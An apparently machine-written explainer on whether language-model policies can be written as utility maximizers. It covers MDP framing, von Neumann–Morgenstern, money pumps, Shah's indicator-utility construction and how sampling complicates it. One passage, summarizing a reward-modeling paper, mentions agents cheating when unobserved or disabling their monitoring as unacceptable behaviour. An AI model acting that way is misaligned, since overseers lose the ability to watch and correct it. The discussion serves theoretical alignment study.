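# Language model policies as utility maximization over token histories

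## What do policy, utility and coherence mean for a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chat assistants run on such models, and people who study AI safety often describe the more capable ones as utility maximizers, a term from economics for agents whose choices score highest on some fixed scale of better and worse. A model that holds an ordinary helpful conversation, one that refuses every request, and one that answers every message with the same string of noise all fit this description if the scale can grade whole conversations down to the last token. Someone who knows only that a model maximizes utility therefore cannot tell which of the three it is. Whether the term can mean more than this depends on what counts as a choice, what the scale ranks, and what people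 mean when they add the word "coherent".

### Writing text as a series of decisions

Text generation fits the standard mathematical model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and a rule for moving from one state to the next. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as all the text so far, including the prompt, and the action as one token from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the vocabulary's size at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. The transition appends the chosen token to the text, so choosing "Paris" after "The capital of France is" always leads to "The capital of France is Paris". Generation stops when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token. Rafailov and colleagues also include a reward, a number for each step, because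 they study training, but the process of generating text doesn't determine what that number should be.

In a conversation, the state also depends on what the user says. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the whole exchange so far, $s_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots, x_t)$, where each $x$ is a message from the user and each $a$ is a reply from the model. After a reply, the user's next message is drawn from an unknown distribution, $x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The transition between turns is therefore stochastic, even though appending a token is deterministic. The token that closes a reply ends the model's turn, but the conversation ends only when the user has nothing more to add or it reaches some outcome, such as a purchase.

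The same division applies to individual tokens. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes agents that run code and read the output. Text from the environment enters these agents' context, but the model does not assign it a probability. A user's words in a chat work the same way. They affect all the text that follows, and the model can influence them through what it writes, but they are not its choices, so an account of its preferences does not have to explain them.

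The *history* is the full sequence of tokens so far, including both the user's and the model's. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every history, the next token or a probability for each possible next token. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) defines the term similarly for agents in general. Because a policy covers every history, it includes conversations that nobody will ever have, and even a very large log of chats shows the model's behavior for only a few of the possible histories. A model has a finite context window of some $L$ tokens, so its policy gives the same output for two long histories with the same last $L$ tokens.

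### From probabilities to a token

The network inside a language model does not itself pick the next token. It computes a score, or logit, $z_a(h)$ for each token $a$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ given the history $h$, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one:

$$\pi_T(a \mid h) = \frac{\exp(z_a(h)/T)}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{V}} \exp(z_b(h)/T)}$$

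The temperature $T$ sets how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature sharpens them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and doubling it flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

*Greedy decoding* always emits the most probable token, which makes the policy deterministic given a rule for breaking ties. *Sampling* draws the token at random from the probabilities. As the temperature $T$ falls toward zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as $T$ grows without limit, the probabilities of all tokens approach equality. Aboulalaâ points out that at any temperature in between, every token keeps some positive probability, however absurd it would be in context. Developers therefore usually exclude the least probable tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps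 only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

Sampling and greedy decoding quickly diverge as a text gets longer. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, sampling reproduces the greedy continuation about once in 2,900 attempts. Greedy decoding may not find the most probable text as a whole, because a slightly less probable first word can lead to a much more probable sentence.

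A network and a decoding rule together define a policy, so one network can yield many policies. Training on a body of text fits the network's probabilities to how often each token follows others in that text. A highly probable continuation is therefore a typical one, but it may be false, so the probabilities do not rank continuations by how good they are.

A strictly deterministic policy is something of an idealization for deployed models. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines why the same prompt can still produce different answers at temperature zero. The main cause is server load, which changes how many requests a server processes together. That number affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and therefore the final scores. Some models no longer let users set the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user supplies,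 according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

### Utility and the things it ranks

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The set of outcomes it ranks is its *preference domain*. For a chat model, these outcomes could be whole token histories, the final states that conversations leave behind (such as a repaired file or a closed support ticket), or events described in words, such as "the user gets a refund". Preferring one sequence of tokens to another is different from preferring refunds to apologies, so a claim about a model's utility function is incomplete unless it specifies the domain.

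The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that preferences over a finite domain need to meet only two conditions for a utility function to exist. They must be complete, meaning the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning an agent who ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, also ranks C at least as high as A. Only the order of the utilities matters at this stage, so the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 2 and 300.

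Economists often infer preferences from behaviour. On the *revealed preference* view, preferring A to B amounts to choosing A from a menu (the set of options available at one choice) that also contains B. Preferences are then automatically complete, since the agent has to choose something, and a language model has to emit some token. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice and is distinct from it. The disagreement matters in practice for chat models because it is easy to collect thousands of a model's choices but harder to find evidence that something stable underlies them.

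Once chance enters, the agent has to rank *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Applied to a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $u$ over complete conversations $h$, this gives

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_h P_\pi(h)\, u(h)$$

where $P_\pi(h)$ multiplies the policy's probabilities for the model's tokens by the probabilities of the user's messages. An expected utility maximizer follows a policy that no other policy beats on this sum. In Levine's version the agent's own model of the world supplies the probabilities of whatever it does not control, so a mistaken agent can maximize expected utility and still do badly. A chat model faces lotteries even under greedy decoding, because the user's replies remain uncertain.

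### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four axioms that preferences over lotteries satisfy exactly when they amount to maximizing expected utility. The first two, completeness and transitivity, are the conditions above applied to lotteries. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, outweighs everything else. Independence requires that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change how the agent ranks the two.

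People regularly violate independence, even though it looks innocuous. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, a person can have \$2,400 for certain or enter a draw in which 33 tickets pay \$2,500, 66 pay \$2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain \$2,400. In the second choice, either 34 tickets pay \$2,400 or 33 tickets pay \$2,500, and the rest pay nothing. Here many people choose the chance of \$2,500. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay (\$2,400 in the first, nothing in the second), and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option the person picks. Independence therefore requires the person to go for the larger prize both times or neither time. Whether someone violates the axiom depends, though, on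 how the outcomes are described. A person who regards getting nothing after turning down a certain \$2,400 as worse than simply getting nothing has not violated it.

The theorem is that preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Results of this type are called *representation theorems*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, one can derive what to prefer from utilities or derive utilities from preferences, and a representation theorem justifies the second approach. The resulting function summarizes the preferences and does not have to correspond to a number stored inside the agent.

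The preferences determine this function up to a choice of zero and unit, so $au + b$ represents the same preferences as $u$ whenever $a$ is positive. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4.

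But the axioms don't restrict which outcomes get high numbers. A traveller with the reverse tastes satisfies them too, and so does one who is indifferent among the three cities. The theorem also takes the list of outcomes as given. Levine gives complete trajectories, meaning everything that happens from start to finish, as one example of possible outcomes, and the proof works for them too.

### Money pumps

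None of this shows that an agent's preferences will satisfy the axioms, or that they ought to. The usual argument that they should uses a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: (A) a full professorship at \$5,000, (B) an associate professorship at \$5,500 and (C) an assistant professorship at \$6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only \$500 in salary, but prefers C to A, because the salary difference is then \$1,000. Starting with A, the academic pays the dean \$20 to exchange it for C, another \$20 to exchange C for B, and another \$20 to exchange B for A. The academic now holds the original contract and is \$60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. No utility function fits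 these preferences, because it would have to satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$.

An academic who knew the dean's whole plan in advance could escape by stopping after the first trade. Gustafsson answers with a different order of offers. The dean first offers contract A for a small fee, and accepting is final and binding. If the academic declines, the dean offers B. If the academic declines again, the last choice is between C and A, with no fee. Reasoning backwards, the academic sees that they would choose C over A at the end. They prefer B to C, so they would accept B if they declined the first offer. But they prefer A minus the small fee to B, so foresight leads them to pay at once for a contract that they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

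A *coherence argument* draws a general lesson from such cases. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that if an agent never plays a dominated strategy, one that does strictly worse than some available alternative, then others can view its choices as following consistent preferences and, under uncertainty, as maximizing expected utility. The argument doesn't determine which preferences those are. Three pizza toppings have six strict orderings, and an agent with any of them avoids the money pump. The argument also depends on what counts as the same outcome, since the academic has lost something only if contract A is the same good after the trades as before them.

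### Three claims that share a word

Calling an AI system coherent may mean only that some utility function fits its behaviour. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; primary author Katja Grace) points out that any history of behaviour passes this test, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others. A helpful model, a model that refuses and a model that outputs noise are therefore all coherent in this sense.

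The claim may instead be that the agent avoids sure losses. This claim concerns preferences over a particular domain, such as contracts or money, and behaviour can contradict it, as the academic's does. It also needs a different kind of support. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that one can prove the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without any substantive assumption about agents, whereas a money-pump argument needs such assumptions, which may be false. The theorem connects the axioms to a utility function but gives no reason to expect that a given chat model, or anything else, obeys the axioms.

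People worried about advanced AI usually have a third property in mind, goal-directedness, which has no agreed definition. AI Impacts uses an intuitive notion in which a goal-directed system behaves similarly across situations and gathers resources, unlike a system that always picks the option labelled "A". Levine treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with a thermostat near the bottom of the scale, a chess engine higher up and humans above that. The safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that coherence in the weak sense cannot establish goal-directedness. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The *Comment* accepts that the conclusion follows but holds that Shah has missed a real connection between the axioms and the pursuit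 of goals.

These claims apply differently to the three models. The refuser accepts no trades, so nobody can pump money out of it, but it doesn't pursue anything in the ordinary sense. The noise-maker probably has nothing to lose, and AI Impacts restricts coherence arguments to entities with preferences that their own choices might thwart. The helpful model is harder to judge. It may steer many different conversations toward the same result, which would be some evidence of a goal. But it may also let a patient user talk it into paying the same refund twice, and this would still be consistent with maximizing a utility function that ranks histories.

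## How can any deterministic chat model be written as a utility maximizer?

A chat model that uses greedy decoding has exactly one next token for every history. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a recipe for a utility function that such a model maximizes, and nobody needs to know what the model is for in order to apply it. (Models that sample need separate treatment.) Write $\pi(h)$ for the token that the policy emits after history $h$. For any history $h$ and any token $a$ that might come next, let

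$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is called the *indicator utility* because it assigns 1 to the token the policy would emit and 0 to any other. A conversation's score is the sum of these values over the tokens the model emits. The user's tokens add nothing to the score, since the model doesn't choose them.

Suppose a user asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the policy answers "Yes". After that question, "Yes" is worth 1 and every other token is worth 0. If another user asks the same about Sydney and the policy begins with "No", then "No" is worth 1 after that question and "Yes" is worth 0. The recipe also gives a model that refuses everything, or one that outputs noise, a point for each token it outputs.

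Shah's proof is that the policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less. If the model emits $N$ tokens in a conversation, the policy scores $N$, and any policy that departs from it even once scores at most $N-1$.

The indicator utility ranks one token highest after every history, so it works whatever the user types. It improves on ranking one exact history above all others, as Grace (2021) does for a creature twitching on the ground in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. If one transcript scores 1 and all others score 0, all replies tie once the user types something that isn't in that transcript.

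### Earlier versions of the recipe

Shah does not present the construction as new and refers readers to the bottom of page 6 of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). That paper proposes learning a reward function from users' feedback and then training an agent to maximize it. To justify this approach, it argues that a suitable reward function exists. It defines $H$ as the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably and does not, for example, cheat when nobody is watching or disable its monitoring. If $H$ is not empty, one can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. An optimal agent will then produce behaviour from $H$ with probability 1.

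Leike and colleagues call this example trivial and turn to the practical difficulties. A learned reward model might lack the capacity to represent such a function, need too much data to learn it, or generalize badly. Still, they find the function's existence encouraging. Shah draws a less positive conclusion from the same fact, because the argument doesn't require $H$ to contain good behaviour and works equally well if $H$ is the set of histories in which the model talks nonsense.

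The formula appeared a year earlier, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Armstrong and Mindermann ask there how an observer could work out what a person wants when the person may be bad at getting it. They split a policy into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. One example combines the indicator reward with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This planner reproduces the policy, since only the policy's own action has a positive reward. They call the planner greedy because it ignores later rewards; the term is unrelated to greedy decoding. Another example reverses both signs. An agent that gets −1 for each of the policy's actions and always picks the action with the lowest reward behaves identically, so the same behaviour also fits an agent that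 does as badly as possible at its aims.

### The problem with short answers

An expected utility maximizer considers the total utility it will receive, so it is not greedy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense and can gain from making a conversation last longer. A co-author of the reward-modeling paper commented on Shah's post that an agent might depart from the policy to collect more utility later, for instance by avoiding a state in which everything ends.

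Suppose that the end token finishes the conversation in the Canberra example. The policy outputs "Yes" and then the end token, which scores 2 points, one for each token. A rival policy starts with "Well", which scores nothing. But the original policy also specifies what to output after "Well", even though it would never choose that word here. Suppose it would continue "that depends on what you mean." and then end. If each word and the full stop count as one token, that continuation has eight tokens, including the end token. The rival can output all eight and score 8, which is six more than the original policy scores under the utility function it is supposed to maximize.

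The usual method of discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, is not enough at ordinary rates. If each point is worth 90% of the one before, the policy scores 1.9 and the rival still scores about 5.1.

The same weakness appears in conversations with several turns. A model that answers a question completely in fifty tokens may get no further messages. If it leaves out one fact and the user returns to ask for it, the follow-up reply can add another fifty points. Whether the omission raises the expected score depends on how likely the user is to return, so the best policy under this scoring would vary with the model's guesses about its users. The problem is much worse for a model that gives short refusals. It doesn't arise for a policy that always fills the maximum permitted length, because no deviation can gain more tokens.

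Shah agreed with the comment and said he had been assuming an infinite horizon, meaning an interaction that never ends. Deviating from the policy cannot add steps there, but discounting is still necessary, because without it the total is infinite both for the policy and for one that deviates from it once. Real chats end, so the recipe has to be modified for them.

### All or nothing

The co-author fixes this by giving the agent utility 0 at every step after it departs from the policy. The rival that outputs "Well" then gets nothing for its eight matching tokens, so the policy scores 2 and the rival scores 0. The reward in the original paper already works this way if $H$ is the set of histories that agree with the policy throughout, because a history that leaves this set can't return to it.

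An even simpler version scores the complete conversation once, at the end:

$$V(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every token the model emitted in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would have emitted} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy never departs from itself, so its utility is 1 in every conversation, whatever the user writes. No conversation has a utility above 1, so no other policy can do better. Another policy's expected utility is 1 minus the probability that it departs from the original policy at some point, so it can tie only if that probability is zero. In the example, "Yes" scores 1 and "Well that depends on what you mean." scores 0.

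$V$ determines what the model does only while the model follows its policy. After one deviation the score is 0 no matter what follows, so every continuation ties. This matters because some interfaces let a developer write the opening of the model's reply and have the model carry on from there. If the developer writes "Well" where the policy would have written something else, the policy still specifies a continuation, because it covers every history. But $V$ gives "Well that depends on what you mean." the same score as "Well" followed by a hundred random tokens. It therefore fits both a helpful model and a model that is helpful until someone else writes part of its reply and then produces garbage.

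### Shrinking weights

A different repair keeps a separate score for each token but makes early tokens count for far more than later ones. Number the model's tokens $t = 1, 2, \dots, N$ across the whole conversation, and write $h_t$ for the history just before token $a_t$. Then let

$$W(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} 3^{-t}\, U(h_t, a_t)$$

Matching the policy is worth 1/3 at the first token, 1/9 at the second, 1/27 at the third, and so on.

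Suppose that the model is about to emit token $t$. Nothing it does now can change what it has already scored. If it emits the policy's token it earns $3^{-t}$ immediately, and it cannot lose this later because no term in the sum is negative. If it emits any other token, it earns 0 at this step. Even if it then matches the policy for the rest of a finite conversation, however long, the later terms add up to less than

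$$\sum_{k=t+1}^{\infty} 3^{-k} = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 3^{-t}$$

The worst conversation that can follow the policy's token is therefore better than the best conversation that can follow a different one.

Any rival policy emits the same tokens as $\pi$ until the first position $t$ where it departs, so the two policies are equally likely to reach that position and have the same score when they do. From there on, $\pi$ adds at least $3^{-t}$ to its score, and the rival adds less than half of that. The rival therefore does worse whenever it departs and the same otherwise, so $\pi$ has the highest expected utility.

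The advantage of $W$ over $V$ is that the argument holds even when the model did not reach its current history by following the policy, for example when a developer wrote part of the reply. In the Canberra example, "Yes" and the end token add 1/3 + 1/9, or about 0.444, under $W$. "Well" and the eight matching tokens after it add about 0.167, and further matches could never raise that total above 1/6. If a developer has already written "Well", following the policy from there still adds about 0.167, whereas departing from it again at the next token adds less than 0.056.

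The base has to be larger than 2 so that one match is worth more than all later matches combined. With a base of 2, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and an endless run of later matches would be worth exactly as much as the one match the model gave up. With a base of 3, that run would be worth half as much.

$W$ would be an absurd description of anyone's priorities. It gives the first token more weight than all the others combined, and after roughly 680 tokens the weights are so small that standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The proof still works because it only requires the weights to be positive.

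### Counting mistakes instead of matches

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a neater repair. It proves that a set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some reward function if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state and the set consists of all policies that keep to these lists. One half of the proof constructs the reward, which is 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. If the state is the whole history and the only permitted action is the token the policy would choose, the score of a conversation is minus the number of times the model departs from the policy.

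Later agreement now adds nothing to the score, so it can't make up for a mistake. In the Canberra example, the policy scores 0 and the rival scores −1. The policy is also strictly best after every history, because following it adds no further mistakes and any departure adds at least one.

This scoring is the indicator utility with 1 subtracted at each token. Adding the same constant to the utility of every complete outcome, here a whole conversation, leaves preferences unchanged. Subtracting 1 per token can change them, because longer answers lose more. Here the short answer loses 2 and the long one loses 9, which reverses their order.

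| How the conversation is scored | "Yes", then stop | "Well", then eight matching tokens | After a deviation, the policy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per match | 2 | 8 | not always best |
| All or nothing ($V$) | 1 | 0 | tied with everything |
| Shrinking weights ($W$) | 0.444 | 0.167 | strictly best |
| Minus one per mistake | 0 | −1 | strictly best |

Shrinking weights still have one advantage over counting mistakes, because $W$ always lies between 0 and 1/2 and so is finite even for a conversation that never ends. Counting would give a model that made mistakes forever a score of minus infinity, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not allow.

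### Why the user makes no difference

None of these repairs depends on what users are likely to write. Under $V$, the policy is certain to get the maximum. Under $W$ or a count of mistakes, the worst outcome after the policy's token is better than the best outcome after any other token. This is true even if the user would answer every deviation with hours of follow-up questions.

It also means that the model's beliefs don't affect which token it chooses. Mistaken expectations about users change the expected scores, but the same token always scores highest.

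By contrast, a model with an ordinary goal, such as getting a customer a refund, would have to predict which message would persuade the company to pay, and its best message would change if its predictions did. Grace describes the twitching creature under the indicator utility as wanting only to make the right twitch in each situation, "with no regard for further consequences". The repaired utilities do allow for further consequences, but they score histories so that no consequence can outweigh the choice of the next token.

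### One utility function for every model

A utility function that gives every conversation the same score, say 0, is far simpler and also fits every policy. The helpful model gets the highest possible score under it, and so do the model that refuses everything and the one that outputs noise.

This degenerate solution is a known problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and the zero function is always among them. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) dismisses it as useless in practice because it makes every other policy optimal as well. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016),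 no single experiment can show that an agent's reward function isn't constant, even if it reveals the agent's entire policy. Conversely, an agent that is indifferent to everything may act just as an agent with a real goal would.

The natural response is to require strict preference, so that a utility function explains a policy only if every departure from the policy scores lower. This excludes the constant function. It also distinguishes the repairs, because $V$ meets the requirement only until the first deviation, while $W$ and the count of mistakes meet it after every history. Each of those two utilities therefore explains only one policy.

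Strictness only partly solved Ng and Russell's problem. Skanda Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their paper, explains that strictness rules out the zero function but not functions arbitrarily close to zero. Dividing $W$ by a billion, for example, gives another strict solution with the same preferences, which is awkward for an algorithm that has to choose particular numbers. Ng and Russell's method therefore looks for the reward function that maximizes the gap between the best action and the next best, summed over all states, with a penalty for large rewards.

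Looking for a wide gap in utility between the best and next best choices makes sense when the candidate utility functions reward reaching particular places or states. But it doesn't rule out a utility function built from the policy itself. A function that subtracts one point for each token that differs from the policy's choice leaves a gap of one point between the policy's token and the next best token after every possible history.

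### What the recipe needs

The recipe relies on two permissions, the first of which is that the utility function may inspect every token. In the Canberra example, if the policy would stop after any one-word answer, "Correct" and the false answer "No" both score 1/9 under $W$, because only the end token matches. Adding a full stop to "Yes" lowers the score by about 0.07, assuming that the policy would stop there too. The preferences are over strings of tokens, so a true answer can rank equally with a false one if neither is what the policy would have said.

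A utility function can express many more preferences if it depends on the full history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of the task "always go in the same direction", which a reward based only on the current state cannot express. Such a reward could make both "always left" and "always right" optimal, but then policies that go left in some places and right in others would also be optimal. If the state includes the whole path so far, the reward can depend on whether each step matches the first. Similarly, a utility over token histories can require a model to keep using British or American spelling, whichever it started with.

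The second permission is to look at the policy before writing down the utility function. $\pi$ appears inside the definition of $U$, and in all the repairs too. Scoring a transcript means running the model at each point where it emitted a token and checking whether it would have emitted the same one. The Texas sharpshooter works in the same order, firing at a barn and then painting a target around the hole. If the developer retrains the model and it starts answering "Yes, it is", the old utility function counts the new reply as a mistake, but the recipe gives another function under which the retrained model is perfect.

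## Does the construction still work when tokens are sampled at random?

The construction for deterministic policies fails when a model samples its tokens at random. A utility function over conversations can still make a sampled policy optimal, but only by making every other policy optimal too. The construction works again if we add the random numbers used in sampling to the history, reward randomness itself, or penalize distance from another model, but each of these changes what it means to maximize utility.

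### Why a random choice has to be a tie

Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and then stops. Its expected utility is

$$0.7\,u(\text{yes}) + 0.3\,u(\text{no})$$

A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time has expected utility $0.7\,u(\text{yes}) + 0.3\,u(\text{no})$. Unless the two utilities are equal, this average is lower than the larger one, so always giving the answer with the higher utility does better. If that answer is "yes", the gain is $0.3\,[u(\text{yes}) - u(\text{no})]$. The 70/30 policy is optimal only if the two answers are equally good, in which case always answering "no" is optimal too.

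Sampling does not maximize expected utility if each answer's utility equals its probability. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. Sampling then has an expected utility of $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, while always answering "yes" has 0.7. Sampling also falls short under the indicator utility. If "yes" has utility 1 and "no" has utility 0, sampling has an expected utility of 0.7, while greedy decoding has 1.

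The same argument covers whole conversations if they have a maximum length. Before the conversation starts, we could draw a token separately for each possible history, using the model's probabilities, and record the results in a table. This table is a deterministic policy. Following a table drawn this way produces each conversation with the same probability as sampling tokens during the conversation, because every token makes the text longer, so no history occurs twice. Sampling is therefore equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random at the start and following it throughout.

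Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every possible table has some chance of being drawn. The sampled policy's expected utility is therefore an average over all deterministic policies, each with a positive weight. It equals the maximum only if all deterministic policies have the same expected utility. Any other randomized policy is also an average of deterministic ones, so in that case it has the same expected utility too.

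For a conversation with a single reply, this means every possible reply to a given prompt has the same utility, whether it is a correct answer, a refusal or a string of random tokens. In longer conversations the utilities may differ, but only in ways the model can't influence on average. For example, a utility function could assign higher utility to conversations that begin with a polite user message, since the model doesn't affect how the user begins.

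Under expected utility theory, an agent may choose at random but never has to. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall the standard result that some deterministic policy is always optimal in a Markov decision process. An optimal agent typically uses just one action in each state.

### What truncated sampling recovers

Top-p sampling and similar methods exclude unlikely tokens, which allows a less trivial utility function. Counting mistakes, as in the deterministic case, still works if only the excluded tokens are treated as mistakes.

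For the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the two most probable at temperature 1, because their combined probability is 0.91. Rescaling makes their probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 0.5 it keeps the same two tokens, with rescaled probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. One utility function fits both policies, and it also fits a model that always emits the less probable of the two tokens. The utility function has to change only when the filter also keeps the third token, as it does at temperature 2.

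The utility function therefore records which tokens are permitted, but not how often the model uses each one. This is a large loss for a chat model, because a model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts has the same permitted tokens as one that gives it half the time, if the filter lets the answer through in both.

### Putting the random seed in the history

A computer samples tokens using random numbers from a generator, and the generator's starting value, the *seed*, determines all of those numbers. If the history includes the random numbers, it determines the model's next token, so the construction for deterministic models applies again.

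One way of sampling makes this especially clear. For each token $a$ in the vocabulary, draw a number $u_a$ evenly between 0 and 1 and compute $g_a = -\ln(-\ln u_a)$, which follows what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution. Then emit the token with the highest total of logit and noise:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ z_a(h) + T g_a \right]$$

This procedure, the *Gumbel-max trick*, selects each token with exactly its softmax probability at temperature $T$. In the yes-or-no example at $T = 1$, the logit of "yes" must exceed that of "no" by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.847. Suppose the logit of "no" is 0 and the draws are 0.2 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". The noise is then −0.476 for "yes" and 0.672 for "no", which gives totals of 0.371 and 0.672, so the procedure selects "no". With the draws swapped, the totals are 1.519 and −0.476, so it selects "yes". Over many draws, it selects "yes" 70% of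 the time.

Economists call this formula the *random utility model*, in which a person chooses the option with the highest sum of a stable utility and a random shock. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, state the correspondence as a formal proposition, with the logits as the stable utility and the temperature as the size of the shock. Economists who study people see only their choices and have to estimate the stable utility, but with an open model it can be read directly. Within a single prompt, the logits always rank the tokens consistently, because any list of numbers has an order. Buchanan and Foster therefore test whether models have stable preferences by comparing choices across different prompts.

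Storing the noise is practical. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use the trick to ask what a sentence would have been if someone had altered the model before it wrote the sentence. They infer noise values that could have produced the original text and run the altered model with them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing. It records the noise behind a text, changes the score specified in the prompt, and replays the noise to get a similar text at a different level.

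With this fix, the utility function ranks combinations of text and random draws. In the example, "no" is the better answer for one pair of draws and the worse answer for the other, although the user, the question and the facts are the same. This is not a preference about answers in the usual sense. Alternatively, one can say that the model gets a new utility function with each token and always maximizes the current one, but then it has no lasting utility function to describe.

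For every transcript, there are noise values that would have made each of its tokens the utility-maximizing choice. So someone who has the transcript but no record of the noise can't show that the model failed to maximize utility.

Even the rule that links noise to tokens is not unique. One program could draw a number between 0 and 1 and emit "yes" if it is below 0.7. Another could emit "no" if the number is below 0.3 and "yes" otherwise. Both programs say "yes" 70% of the time, but they give different answers for 60% of the draws. If a utility function makes one of them optimal for every draw, the other is therefore suboptimal in more than half of its conversations.

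Ravfogel and colleagues discuss this ambiguity because it affects their counterfactual sentences. They prove that if the program adds independent noise from one common distribution to each logit, and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. The assumption that the noise is independent and has a common distribution doesn't follow from those probabilities, and they defend it mainly by its long use in research on human choice.

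### Adding an entropy bonus

Another approach leaves the noise out of the history and adds a reward for spreading probability over several answers. The *entropy* of a distribution $q$ over replies $y$ measures this spread:

$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\ln q(y)$$

It is zero if one reply is certain and highest if all replies are equally probable. An *entropy-regularized objective* adds it to the expected reward with some weight $\tau$:

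$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(x,y) + \tau H(q)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Given any sampled policy $\pi$, let the reward be $r(x,y) = \tau \ln \pi(y \mid x)$. Substituting this gives

$$J(q) = \tau \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y)} = -\tau\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The last expression contains the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective reaches its maximum of 0 only when $q$ equals $\pi$. A sampled policy is now strictly optimal, which is impossible under ordinary expected utility.

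For the yes-or-no example with $\tau = 1$, the reward is −0.357 for "yes" and −1.204 for "no".

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" 70%, "no" 30% | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| "Yes" 50%, "no" 50% | −0.780 | 0.693 | −0.087 |
| Always "no" | −1.204 | 0 | −1.204 |

Always answering "yes" earns the most reward but gets no bonus. An even split gets the largest bonus but says "no" too often.

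The argument extends to multi-turn conversations if the reward sums $\tau \ln \pi$ over all the model's tokens and the bonus does the same for the model's choice probabilities. The user's probabilities cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so the model doesn't need to predict what the user will say.

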